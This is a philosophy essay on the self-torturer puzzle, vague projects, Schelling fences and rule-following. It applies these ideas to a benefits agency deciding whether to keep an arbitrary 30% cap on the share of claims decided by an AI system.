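This explains why Barry, with his bad back and his single injection, has to take the money. He gets only one offer, and accepting it won't ruin his life, so his wish for a life without much pain doesn't permit him to refuse. It would permit him to refuse if scientists all over his university were running similar experiments. Under this definition, the self-torturer with amnesia also seems not to be at fault, because he doesn't know that he faces a series.

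Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's preferences seem reasonable only because we see a project behind them. His refusal to sell a relatively painless life at any price shows a commitment to having one. This is their reply to the objection that Quinn described only preferences, not projects. They doubt that anyone could describe a self-torturer who seemed sensible but had no such project.

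They see no mystery in how he knows when to stop. If you take a break from an important memo to browse the web, no single extra second of browsing will keep you from finishing the memo. You stop while there is still enough time to finish it, without tossing a coin or setting a limit.

### The agency's two projects

The directors of the benefits agency want an affordable service and a staff able to correct the agency's own decisions. Both goals are vague, and refusing a step is a general means to the second. Their judgements might look like this:

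| Share automated | Affordable service? | Staff able to correct decisions? | Stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 5% | Clearly not | Clearly | Too early |
| Around 15% | Hard to say | Clearly | Hard to say |
| Around 30% | Clearly | Clearly | Acceptable |
| Around 38% | Clearly | Hard to say | Hard to say |
| Around 60% | Clearly | Clearly not | Too late |

If the finance ministry's official asks at 30% why the directors won't go to 31%, they can now answer without claiming that the next step is harmful or that they had made a plan. They can say that they have to stop somewhere and may stop here, even though 31% would also have been fine.

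On this answer, refusing is rational, but the directors aren't bound by the number 30. If they go on to 31% or 32% and stop there, they have done nothing wrong, just as the woman who planned 25 and stopped at 26 did nothing wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account doesn't require the agency to draw a line, and an agency that has drawn one may ignore it as long as it stays within the range.

Stopping is also harder for a board than for someone browsing the web, who can stop without deciding to. For a board to stop, somebody has to propose refusing the savings, and the best argument for doing so is that the agency must refuse at some point and this point is as good as any. Each director can leave that unpleasant job to a successor. The requirement applies to the agency over its whole history, but Tenenbaum and Raffman write about individuals and don't say who in an organisation has to act on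 it.

A further problem arises if nobody does. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that a dying author who has written only a few pages has no permission to spend her last hours typing, because she can no longer finish. Similarly, if the agency is at 70% and has no prospect of replacing its officers, it can no longer succeed in keeping a staff that can correct decisions. The directors then no longer have permission to refuse the remaining money for the sake of that project. They could adopt a humbler goal, such as keeping enough people to notice when the system breaks down. But Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that this kind of rationality requires only that people revise goals they can't jointly achieve, and it isn't guaranteed to determine how. Their account, like White's rule, is therefore least useful to the agency that has delegated the most.

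### Whether the failure has a date

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, thinks there may be moments at which a person goes wrong even if no single step is irrational. If so, an auditor may be able to point to the meeting at which the directors went wrong. Andreou distinguishes what a person completes in a moment from what the person is doing at that moment. A cook who turns on the oven is already making a cake, even if the kitchen burns down soon afterwards. Similarly, the would-be author who reads one more article may, at that moment, be frittering away her life. Reading the article isn't wrong, but frittering away her life conflicts with her goal.

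Tenenbaum replies in Philosophical Inquiries that frittering away one's life is like killing someone, which you can't be doing if the person doesn't die, whereas you can be crossing a street even if you never reach the other side. If the author reforms next year, it will turn out that she wasn't frittering away her life, so she wasn't accountable for doing so this afternoon.

An agency's decline seems closer to the street example. A shop is running down its stock even if it reorders before the shelves are empty, and an auditor could likewise truthfully report at 35% that the agency is running down its staff. That wouldn't yet be a criticism, since running the staff down that far may be acceptable. The fault lies in running it down too far, and until that happens Tenenbaum can say that the directors aren't running it down too far.

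Andreou has a possible answer, because she thinks that what a person is doing depends partly on their dispositions and capacities. If the directors approve every step, and nothing in their procedures would ever lead them to refuse one, the auditor has grounds at 35% to object to how they decide. The directors couldn't answer that objection by showing that the last step did no harm.

### When the permission applies

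Tenenbaum and Raffman acknowledge that the permission has limits. For example, you may not type a few more pages while someone you love is in a burning building. But they say little about where the limits lie, and White argues that this leaves the puzzle unsolved.

In his example, the nuclear power plant near your office has malfunctioned and is releasing more radiation than normal. The authorities advise leaving for a few weeks. You have two vague projects, to live a long and healthy life and to write a decent article on practical rationality. Staying might not ruin your chance of a reasonably long life, but you have reason to think it would shorten your life considerably. Leaving won't hurt the article, because the deadline is far off and you can write at home. Yet typing in your office is still a general means to the article, so you seem to have permission to stay there and type, which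 is an absurd result.

White suggests a modest principle to exclude it. If one option would substantially advance an important project, and taking or forgoing the other would make no appreciable difference to any project, you should take the first. But the same principle seems to require the self-torturer to go all the way to setting 1,000, because each payment advances his money project and refusing any single step makes no appreciable difference to his pain. So Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain why he may turn down the money when you may not stay and type.

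They could point to the size of the payments. At setting 300 he already has $3 million, and another $10,000 adds a third of one percent, which is hardly substantial progress towards having enough. This argument works for Quinn's figures but fails if the payments are large enough, and Tenenbaum and Raffman themselves suggest raising them to preserve the puzzle.

A better reply is that the move to 301 belongs to a series of moves that would together ruin the self-torturer's life, while leaving your office isn't part of a series of departures that would together ruin the article. This reply fits Tenenbaum's later view that you have to take an option that serves some of your goals better and has no bearing on the others. Leaving the office comes close to being such an option.

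Under this reply, whether the directors may refuse an offer depends on which series the choice belongs to. Suppose a flood triples the number of claims for a month, and the supplier offers to let the AI system decide the extra ones for that month only. The directors may refuse if this is really step 31 of the series, but not if it is a single offer like Barry's. A supplier who understood the argument would describe every step as a single offer. White's own rule handles this better, since the directors can ask whether a reasonable plan made at the start would have provided for floods.

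### Whether the goals are vague at all

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), the philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that people have vague projects. He argues that a writer wants her book to be better rather than worse and finished sooner rather than later, instead of aiming for a vague level of "good enough". Both goals are graded, so every improvement counts for something, and she can trade one off against the other, if only roughly.

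Chappell treats other examples the same way. A shepherd piles up stones to find his way in the hills. The pile will either be enough for that or not, and he doesn't care whether it deserves to be called a cairn. When a goal contains a vague word, Chappell advises checking whether the word captures what you want or is just a convenient label for something that comes in degrees. He allows one possible exception, a child on a first flight who longs to be inside a cloud, because there may be no fact about whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

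"A staff able to correct its own decisions" does look like a convenient label. The directors want to catch wrong decisions, and with fewer officers they will catch fewer. Step 31 then does a little harm, which somebody might estimate and compare with the million dollars. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on vague projects, the Self-Torturer, and the sorites*, raises the related worry that vague projects may only be instances of the paradox of the heap.

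Chappell is probably right about many goals, including much of this one. But treating goals as matters of degree may not remove the puzzle, which can remain even when the harms are slight but noticeable. Tenenbaum notes in the symposium that repeated gambles produce a very similar structure without a vague threshold. Suppose each step gives the agency an independent 1% chance of permanently losing its ability to correct decisions. The directors might accept that risk for a million dollars a year. Over 100 steps, the chance of losing that ability rises to about 63%, which they might refuse at any price. Yet as long as the agency still has the ability, each step offers the same trade as the one before.

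Institutions may also have more goals like the child's than individuals do, because laws contain vague words. If a statute orders the agency to keep "sufficient trained staff", the directors have to care whether their staff is sufficient. Chappell could say that they really want to avoid losing in court, which either happens or doesn't. That is true of some directors, but others want to obey the law whether or not anyone sues.

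### From terrible to great

Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum that the self-torturer has no best setting, but she thinks "good enough" is the wrong test. Suppose he finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find setting 20 great. Stopping at 0 then seems irrational, because a great option was available.

She distinguishes two kinds of appraisal. A relational appraisal compares options with each other, as preferences do. A categorial appraisal puts an option in a category, such as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good or great. Preferences can run in a loop even though the categories are ordered. The self-torturer might find the low settings bad or satisfactory, the middle ones satisfactory to great, and the high ones increasingly worse, from satisfactory through bad to terrible. The boundaries between categories are vague, so no single move takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly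 worse than good.

Andreou uses the categories to partly explain what makes an option acceptable. If any options have no higher-ranked rival, only those are acceptable. If every option has one, as in the self-torturer's loop, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. Someone who can get only bad or terrible results may therefore accept a bad one, but someone who can get a good result may not accept a merely satisfactory one.

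Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, quotes Andreou's book *Choosing Well* on why preferences alone are not enough. A self-torturer who stops at 300 has settled for a setting he likes less than 301. If that is permissible, it seems ad hoc to condemn him for ending at 1,000 merely because he likes 1,000 less than 0. Categories distinguish the two outcomes, because 300 is good and 1,000 is terrible.

For the agency, this test is stricter about overly cautious limits. Suppose the directors consider a service satisfactory at 15% automation and good at 30%. Tenenbaum and Raffman could let the directors stop at 15% if both their goals were acceptably met, but Andreou would say that they had stopped too soon.

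Her test can help an agency that has gone too far, but only up to a certain level. Take the directors who are sure that a jump of up to 30 steps is worth the money and that a jump of 40 or more isn't. At 60%, they still prefer staying where they are to going to 100%, so their preferences among the remaining levels form a loop, and Andreou would have them stop while the result is merely bad. From 61% on, they don't clearly prefer any remaining level to 100%. Full automation is then the only remaining option with no other ranked above it, so if the directors apply her test only to the levels that remain, they will go all the way to 100%.

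Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, examines whether categories can play this role for someone with the self-torturer's preferences. In his earlier reply in *Philosophical Inquiries*, he accepts the use of categories for a single goal. The self-torturer might begin by wanting as much money as possible and no pain, discover that he can't have both, and settle for "a significant amount of money" and "just a little pain". But Tenenbaum doesn't see what could make a whole package of money and pain good or bad overall. He doesn't accept that the strength of the person's desires could, because he doubts that strength of desire has any role in this kind of rationality. If the package is good only because it satisfies the revised goals, he thinks he and Andreou may differ in little more than notation.

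The question is more pressing for an agency than for an individual. Andreou allows categories to differ from person to person, which causes no trouble when the person who makes the choice also bears the consequences. But an agency's directors, the ministry and the claimants could agree on exactly how much 30% automation would save and how many officers would remain, and still disagree about whether the result is good.

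Thoma makes a different objection, that preferences alone can rule out more options than Andreou thinks. Option A is "covered" by option B if the chooser prefers B to A and to everything that A beats. Thoma suggests that a rational person faced with a series of choices should never knowingly end up with a covered option. A setting with mild pain and a decent sum of money should cover one with torture, so this rule excludes the torture setting without using any categories.

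However, the rule gives the agency's directors little guidance. They prefer 70% only to the levels from 40% to 69%. They prefer 0% to all of those and to 70% itself, so 0% covers 70%, as it does every higher level. But nothing covers 69%, because the directors clearly prefer it to 39%, and none of the levels they prefer to 69% clearly beats 39%. Nothing covers 0% either. The rule therefore permits every limit from 0% to 69%. Real directors with less regular preferences might get more guidance from it, and Thoma expects a coherent person's uncovered options to be the good or great ones. But knowing that limits in the thirties are good and limits in the fifties are bad would narrow these directors' choice far more.

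Thoma doesn't think preferences are decisive either. People usually form them near the end of deliberation by combining their attitudes to features such as money and pain, and they can get the result wrong. She thinks this also counts against Andreou's categories. Directors who call 30% "good", for example, have had to combine cost and staffing in much the same way. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) also criticises Andreou's book.

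### Constant second-guessing

Andreou and Tenenbaum also disagree about changes of mind. In Tenenbaum's example, Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200, then drops the idea ten minutes later, even though fatherhood requires a $200 instructional DVD. Tenenbaum says Larry isn't irrational unless he does this so often that his finances become unacceptable. Andreou thinks something has already gone wrong if Larry's changes of mind reduce his finances from good to merely satisfactory.

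In *Micromanagement and Poor Self-Control*, to which Williamson replied in 2024, Andreou uses repeated second thoughts to explain some failures of self-control. The usual explanation is that a "foreign force" takes over, meaning a part of your psychology you don't identify with, such as a craving. Andreou thinks some people stay in control throughout but manage themselves badly. Like a micromanaging boss, they keep reconsidering a good plan until they reach a result they find unacceptable. Her remedy includes habits that limit how much they deliberate.

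This fits the agency well. Its directors could reach 60% just by commissioning a careful review of the limit at 30%, another at 31%, and so on, without being weak or reckless.

Williamson doubts that second-guessing is enough to explain such failures. A rational planner deliberates with the plan in mind, so thinking again should bring him back to it. If the writer who meant to stop playing his video game on day 11 thinks again and keeps playing, something else must be pulling him away. Williamson points out that the plan is abstract, whereas the game is in front of him on a bright screen. The writer can't endorse being moved by that difference, even if he endorses his liking for the game, so the explanation again involves a foreign force. Williamson concludes that both explanations are needed, because second-guessing only gives the foreign force opportunities to act.

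His argument assumes that a rational person carries out a plan unless some belief or preference has changed. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject that assumption. They can treat endless second-guessing as another pattern that is irrational as a whole, without positing a foreign force at any point in it.

Williamson's practical warning doesn't depend on who is right. Over a long project, even someone with sensible habits will occasionally reconsider the plan, probably on the days when he least feels like working. Similarly, a benefits agency has to settle a budget every year, and someone is most likely to suggest reconsidering its limit on delegating decisions to AI when money is short.

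## Why keep a line whose exact place is arbitrary

The benefits agency has reached its limit of 30%, and the finance ministry's official proposes 31%. White's rule lets the directors accept, and so does Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, because 31% is also a sensible place to stop. If the directors have a good reason to refuse, it probably isn't about the difference between 30% and 31%. It is about what they and their successors are likely to do if they have no number to keep to. That reason is clearest as an argument with four premises:

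1. The agency has to stop somewhere within a range of acceptable levels.
2. No level in the range has a better claim than its neighbours.
3. If the agency leaves its stopping point open, it is likely to go past the range.
4. If it adopts a line that everyone can recognise, it is less likely to go past the range.

The agency should therefore adopt one level in the range as its limit, and it shouldn't cross that limit just because it had no reason to pick that exact level.

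Under this conclusion, the directors may still move the limit if the AI system improves a great deal or if they find that they misjudged the range. They only have to reject the official's argument that they must give up the 30% limit because nobody can explain why it isn't 31%. Premises 3 and 4 are predictions about behaviour, so they could be true of some agencies and not others.

### Picking a number

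Few philosophers who accept Quinn's description of the self-torturer reject premise 1. MacIntosh is an exception. He defends going to the highest setting, arguing that at any lower setting the self-torturer is worse off than he would be at some other one. Andreou reports this argument but doesn't accept it.

Premise 2 is easiest to see when every step is identical. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker who runs the same small risk of cancer with each cigarette. Nothing about the 400th cigarette gives her a reason to stop there rather than at the 401st.

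In that situation it makes sense to pick a limit arbitrarily. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, argues that when it is vague where best to stop, rational agents use "symmetry-breaking techniques". Drawing lots is an example, since it selects an option when none is clearly better than the rest. The directors could first agree on a safe region, say 25% to 34%, well inside the vague boundaries of the acceptable range, and then draw one of those ten whole numbers, perhaps 28%, from a hat.

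But the draw gives the agency no reason to stay at 28%. When it gets there, the official may suggest drawing again from the higher numbers in the hat, all of which are safe. On average, two or three more draws will take the agency to 34%, the highest number in the hat. The official can then point out that 35% is no worse than 34%, because the edge of the safe region is as arbitrary as the number first drawn.

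MacIntosh would attribute this to ordinary weakness of will, which he thinks explains any procrastination that vagueness seems to cause. Even if he is right, the directors still need to know how likely they are to be weak-willed.

### Twenty reviews in a row

Suppose that every level from 20% to 39% is an acceptable place to stop and that 40% is too far. The agency is at 20% and has no limit. At each level the directors hold a review and either approve the next step or stop for good. The agency reaches 40% only if the directors approve 20 times in a row.

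If each review has an independent 5% chance of ending in refusal, the chance of 20 approvals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the chance of 20 approvals is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The risk of overshooting falls below 5% only if each review has about a 14% chance of ending in refusal, even though nobody can fault the step under review.

Real reviews aren't independent, because the same people sit on many of them and some boards are much more compliant than others. Suppose half the agencies have boards that never refuse and half have boards that refuse 10% of the time. The average chance of refusal is still 5%, but the share of agencies that reach 40% rises from 36% to 56%.

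But directors may become warier as they watch their officers leave. If the chance of refusal rises by one percentage point at each review, from 1% at the first to 20% at the last, the agency reaches 40% only about 10% of the time. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for an agency that can notice its losses early than for one that can't notice them until something goes wrong.

The assumption that a refusal is final probably matters most. A finance ministry that is turned down this year can ask again next year. If a refusal only postpones the step, a 5% chance of refusal raises the average number of reviews the agency needs to reach 40% from 20 to about 21, but the agency always gets there. To stop it, the directors have to treat some refusal as final, which means adopting a line.

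### One lapse and the next

Premise 4 needs an explanation of how a number with no special merit could change what anyone does. George Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, offers one for individuals. He starts from experiments on how people and animals value rewards that they have to wait for, which fit a hyperbolic curve:

present value = value if immediate ÷ (1 + k × delay)

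Here k measures impatience. The curve is steep at short delays, so a person may prefer a larger, later reward while both are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is soon available.

Suppose that on each of four days you can have either a reward worth 60 that day or one worth 100 the next day, and that k is 1 per day. Today's small reward is worth 60 to you now, and the large one is worth only 100 ÷ 2 = 50, so you take the small one. But if you chose for all four days at once, the small rewards would be worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 and the large ones 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so you would choose the large ones.

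Ainslie thinks willpower largely consists of seeing a single choice as if it decided the whole series. A recovering alcoholic treats tonight's drink as a test case. If she has it, she will expect to drink on other nights too, so she stands to lose everything she hoped to gain from staying sober. In experiments Ainslie cites, people chose the larger, later reward more often after the experimenters pointed out that their current choice might predict their future ones. Making the first choice binding for the whole series had a larger effect.

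He also describes research in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself didn't. At least in that case, the danger of a lapse came from what the volunteers thought they had done.

The weak point of such a personal rule is the word "relevant". The drinker can tell herself that today is special, so drinking today is no evidence of what she will do tomorrow. If she believes this, the exception may not weaken the rule. But an excuse that is available every night will ruin it. An exact limit, such as one glass, makes it harder for her to deny that she has crossed it.

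This explanation doesn't fit the self-torturer perfectly. His preferences never reverse, so hyperbolic discounting isn't what tempts him. He could still treat the move to 301 as a test case, but only if he would keep going afterwards. The woman who planned to stop at 25 went on to 26 but stopped there.

An institution keeps minutes of its lapses, so its staff, its supplier and the ministry can all use one lapse to predict the next.

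That also makes a broken line dangerous. Ainslie warns that judging ourselves by our lapses makes self-control stronger but also more volatile. An addict may break so many resolutions that she can't think of another one she would believe, which he compares to bankruptcy. An agency that crosses its own limit could likewise find that nobody takes the next one seriously.

The earlier calculation can include this risk. Suppose the agency draws a line at 30%, and reviews below that level still refuse 5% of the time. The table shows the results for different chances that the line holds when the agency reaches it, and that each review refuses after the agency has crossed it.

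| Line at 30%? | Chance that the line holds | Chance of refusal at each later review | Chance of reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | 5% | 36% |
| Yes | 70% | 5% | 11% |
| Yes | 70% | 1% | 16% |
| Yes | 20% | 1% | 44% |

If crossing the line cuts later refusals to 1%, the line helps only if it holds at least about a third of the time. The figures are invented, but the lesson probably applies to real agencies. A board that expects to give way as soon as someone presses it may be better off with no limit than with one it will break.

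### Fences on a slope

A line works this way only if people notice when someone crosses it, and they notice some lines more easily than others. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate can often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out (a focal point, or Schelling point), because each expects the others to notice it too. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) proposed using these points as lines not to cross.

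In his main example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might sensibly take five pills and plan to stop there, while he can still trust himself. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous, he will always find more pills worth taking. So the original Gandhi should swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

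The agency is more like Gandhi than like the self-torturer in one respect, which is that its values change along the way. The officers who leave at each step are those most likely to object to the next one, and each new director learns the job in a slightly more automated agency. Directors who set a limit at 20% can't count on the board at 40% to care about the same things. This gives them a reason to set the limit early that Quinn's self-torturer lacks, although they may not be able to bind a later board.

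Scott Alexander also describes playing a computer game the night before work. At midnight, ten more minutes will always seem better than stopping. But if he chose midnight as his limit earlier in the evening, his choice is between stopping and abandoning his only credible limit, which would probably mean playing all night. He thinks 12:10 would be a less natural limit, even though ten minutes' sleep hardly matters.

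Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. Midnight is a better line than 12:10, although it is no better as a time to stop. Similarly, 30% and 31% are equally good places for the agency to stop, but 30% is easier to remember and defend. A rule that officers decide every refusal of benefit might be easier still, because people can see that the agency has broken it without calculating a percentage. A number chosen at random, such as 28%, has no such advantage, so the agency would have to publicise it.

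A conspicuous line can also unite people who would otherwise defend only their own interests. Scott Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest are split equally among 51 religions. The believers have a majority only if they stand together. If each group does nothing when the government bans another, the atheists can soon ban whichever religion they like. The agency's housing officers and disability officers may be just as indifferent to automating each other's work. A limit on the whole caseload gives them something to defend together, even if they disagree about why it matters.

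He admits that some limits survive exceptions. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much controversy, and he suggests that tradition has turned exceptions to free speech like this one into Schelling points. So crossing one line needn't lead to crossing many more if another conspicuous line lies just beyond it. An agency that moved its limit from 30% to exactly one third might be able to stop there, but if it moved to 31%, it would have more trouble explaining why it wouldn't move to 32%.

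### Why 56 miles an hour is speeding

People have to follow legal rules even when they can see no harm in breaking them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. Its purpose is to restrict driving to responsible people, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, as when a restaurant's "no dogs" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, as when the same rule lets in a bear.

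In Schauer's view, a real rule is an "entrenched" generalisation, which gives people a reason to follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If an official treats such a rule as a rule of thumb, and ignores it whenever breaking it would better serve its purpose, it isn't really a rule for that official.

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour doesn't mark the exact point at which driving becomes dangerous. But, as Schauer explains, a police officer enforcing it decides only how fast a car was going, and has no power to decide what speed should be unlawful. A standard, such as an instruction to "ensure safe driving", would leave her much more to decide. A driver caught at 56 can correctly say that the limit could just as well have been 56, but that isn't a defence. The agency's directors can give the finance ministry's official the same answer.

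Schauer defends such rules partly because they can prevent more mistakes than they cause. Following a rule faithfully leads to some silly results, but so does letting fallible officials decide when a result is silly. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Surely it isn't, if the mistakes are equally serious. The agency's possible mistakes are not equally serious. Stopping at 30% when 35% would have been fine costs $5 million a year, which the agency can recover later by moving the limit. If it goes to 60%, it may lose a skill that takes years to rebuild.

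Rules also settle who gets to decide. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at 30. If Congress decided that 35 was a better measure of maturity, Schauer says, we would think it had done something wrong, even if 35 were better. Likewise, if a legislature set the agency's limit, directors who crossed it because it was arbitrary would be making a decision that belonged to the legislature.

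This defence applies much better to institutions than to the self-torturer. Schauer says rules have little or no role where one decision-maker does everything, and the self-torturer sets his own limit, applies it and lives with the result. A board that sets its own limit is somewhere in between. But Schauer allows that a person may reasonably give up the power to make exceptions if she fears she underestimates how often she is wrong.

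A rule also doesn't have to be absolute. In Schauer's description of American law, officials generally follow a rule unless a quick look reveals a very strong reason not to. A backlog that left thousands of claimants without money might justify exceeding 30% for a while. Another million dollars wouldn't, because the directors foresaw it when they set the limit.

### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) described a view in which rules such as "keep promises" are only rules of thumb, useful because they save us from estimating consequences every time we act. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, he suggested that some conflicts between duty-based ethics and human welfare come from "superstitious 'rule worship'". Directors who turn down a million dollars because of a number they admit they picked more or less at random seem open to that charge.

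Replying that crossing the line would weaken it isn't enough. On the view Smart describes, the consequences of breaking a promise already include the damage to people's faith in promising, which is often decisive. Suppose the directors have counted the savings, the lost officers, the precedent, the damage to the limit's credibility and the chance that they are wrong about all of these, and still find that 31% is better. If they kept to the limit, they would be rejecting the better option for the sake of a number. The objection accepts premises 1 to 3 but challenges the use of premise 4, because a policy of keeping to the line could make overshooting less likely even though this particular crossing is safe.

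The legal theorist Larry Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, thinks this conflict is unavoidable. A legislature can be right to impose a strict limit because agencies allowed to make exceptions would make too many bad ones. An agency can still be right to break the limit when its exception is a good one, and the legislature may then be right to punish the agency even though it acted rightly.

He argues that rewording the rule won't help. If the directors may cross the line whenever the reasons for crossing outweigh the reasons for keeping to it, including the value of having a line, they are back to judging every step on its merits. Giving the rule some fixed extra weight, as Schauer does, doesn't solve the problem either, because the directors would then have to keep to the line even when the reasons for crossing are stronger, if they are stronger by less than that weight.

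Schauer largely accepts the conflict, which he calls the "asymmetry of authority". It can be rational for an official to do what she thinks best, and equally rational for whoever designs her job to prevent her. He considers severely punishing officials who break a rule and turn out to be wrong, and not punishing those who turn out to be right, so that officials would break rules only when nearly certain. Larry Alexander replies that too many officials would still be wrongly convinced they were right, and that people are reluctant to punish an honest mistake.

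Alexander seems to be right about the gap, but it doesn't support the official's argument. The directors may occasionally have good enough reasons to cross the line, but those reasons will concern the savings, the claimants or the staff. The arbitrariness of the 30% figure isn't such a reason, because the figure was just as arbitrary when they had good reason to adopt it.

Such occasions may also be rarer than they look. In the earlier example, once the agency has crossed to 31%, its chance of reaching 40% is about 63% if each later step has a 5% chance of being refused at review, and about 91% if each has a 1% chance. Directors who believed those figures would refuse the step to 31% by Smart's own standard. The objection is strong only if they have good reason to think they could stop at 31%.

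### Simply stopping later

Some agents have such grounds. The person in Tenenbaum and Raffman who browses the web and still finishes the memo needs no limit, so premise 3 is false for her. If the directors can't do the same, one could say they need better judgement rather than an arbitrary number.

The objection can be extended to premise 4. If the directors have the resolve to refuse at 30% because of a number, they could use it to refuse at 35% because the agency has gone far enough. If they lack that resolve, they will ignore the number too. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, follows the business scholar Clayton Christensen in arguing that people sometimes ignore their fences, or never build them, because they consider only the marginal cost of crossing, as the finance ministry's official does.

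The objection succeeds for a fully rational agent, so the case for an arbitrary limit depends on the directors being fallible. Refusing to delegate more takes less resolve when there is a line, because the director who wants to go on has to make the awkward proposal, rather than the director who wants to stop. A line also lets an auditor or a journalist see at once if the agency has passed 30%.

It is also not enough for people to know where they are heading. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) points out that a bad habit is one that insight alone hasn't cured. The experiments Ainslie cites suggest that people with the same resolve choose differently once they see their choices as linked. But those experiments tested individuals choosing between rewards, so they support premise 4 only indirectly when the chooser is a board.

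Directors who are sure they would stop in time can check their own record. A board with a one-in-seven chance of refusing each step would probably stop somewhere between 20% and 39%, and would approve 15 steps in a row only about 10% of the time. If the directors have just approved every step from 20% to 35%, they have some reason to doubt that they would stop in time, and they still have time to set a limit.

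## The reply that one stopping point is best

The case for keeping an arbitrary line depends on the assumption that no level in the acceptable range is a better stopping point than its neighbours. Defenders of standard decision theory reject this. They think one level is best, or would be if people's aims were exact, and that anyone who always prefers the next step has misjudged at least one step.

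Let V(n) be how good setting n is for the self-torturer, counting both money and pain. The changes from one setting to the next must add up to the overall change:

V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)]

He prefers 0 to 1,000, so the left side is negative. A negative sum must have at least one negative term, so at least one step makes him worse off. If he prefers to take that step anyway, he is making a mistake.

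Chappell uses averages to make the same point in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). Suppose the pain from 100 turns of the dial outweighs the money received for them. Then the average turn is a bad trade, and if the turns get worse as they go on, the hundredth is certainly a bad trade too.

Budolfson, who sets out this reply on behalf of standard theory, compares it with the textbook economics of pollution. Allowing a little pollution benefits society because of what it lets people produce. As pollution increases, one more unit eventually does more harm than good. The optimal level is just before that unit, and economists design pollution taxes to steer firms towards it. We can imagine that the self-torturer's pain comes from a pollutant he can never escape, which is slightly irritating at first and excruciating in high concentrations. A defender of standard theory can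 say that if the textbook analysis is right about society, it should be right about the self-torturer too.

The best stopping point can lie in the middle only if later steps are worse trades than earlier ones. Perhaps extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, or extra pain matters more to someone who is already suffering. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), also by Chappell, removes both possibilities. In its version, each turn of the dial brings a short burst of euphoria and a permanent increase in pain, and every burst is equally good and every increase equally bad. If 1,000 turns do far more harm than good, so does each one, and nobody should turn the dial even once.

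This is a problem for the benefits agency example, where the steps were all equal. If every step saves the same amount and does the same harm, directors who prefer 0% to 100% should refuse the first step. They have a reason to start and then stop only if losing an officer does more harm when fewer remain, which seems likely.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that nothing guarantees a tipping point before the self-torturer would pay back all his money. If the values V(n) exist, the sum does guarantee one, so their reply works only if no such values describe what he cares about. They think that beyond some vague threshold, no amount of money makes up for his pain. Chappell finds such a threshold hard to believe. Someone who cared about it might mind going from 19 points of pain to 25 more than going from 0 to 19, just because the last six points cross the vague boundary of what counts as "relatively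 pain-free".

### Finding the hidden cost

If some step does the self-torturer more harm than good, he can fairly ask what the harm is, since he feels no worse after any step. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy try to show where Quinn's argument goes wrong. In their proposal, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders, each time describing what he feels in words such as "slightly painful". He then gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

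He might have used "moderately painful" in 3.7% of his reports on one setting and 4% on the next, and "slightly painful" in all the others. He describes the first and last settings differently, so the frequencies must change somewhere between them. Arntzenius and McCarthy think he would be unreasonable not to treat such a change as evidence of more pain.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same to the self-torturer as he moves up the dial. If setting 1 felt exactly like 0, setting 2 exactly like 1, and so on, then setting 1,000 would be as painless as 0. They compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. It can't measure a small rise in voltage, but if the voltage keeps rising, the display will at some point change from 0 to 1.

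They allow that two neighbouring settings may seem identical when he compares only those two, because what he has just felt can affect what he feels next, or because his memory blends the two experiences. They suggest treating each setting as a set of probabilities. At setting 10 he might have an 18% chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given moment, and at setting 11 a 19% chance. He can then ask whether $10,000 is worth being slightly uncomfortable for an extra 1% of his life.

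Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about how he would describe the same setting on other occasions. Elson, who defends standard theory, sets aside the problem of imperceptible steps and admits he hasn't solved it. If a step really makes no difference to how someone feels, he says, it is hard to see how turning down $10,000 could be justified.

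An agency can mostly ignore this dispute, because a wrongly refused claim does harm whether or not a director notices it. If step 31 adds one wrong refusal per 10,000 claims, an agency that decides a million claims a year will wrongly refuse 100 more people annually, though its staff may not notice any change.

### Differences too small to count

Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain why people would keep preferring the next step. They draw on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who found that people often simplify a choice by ignoring the ways in which the options are similar. If two options are about equally painful but one brings much more money, people choose based on the money alone.

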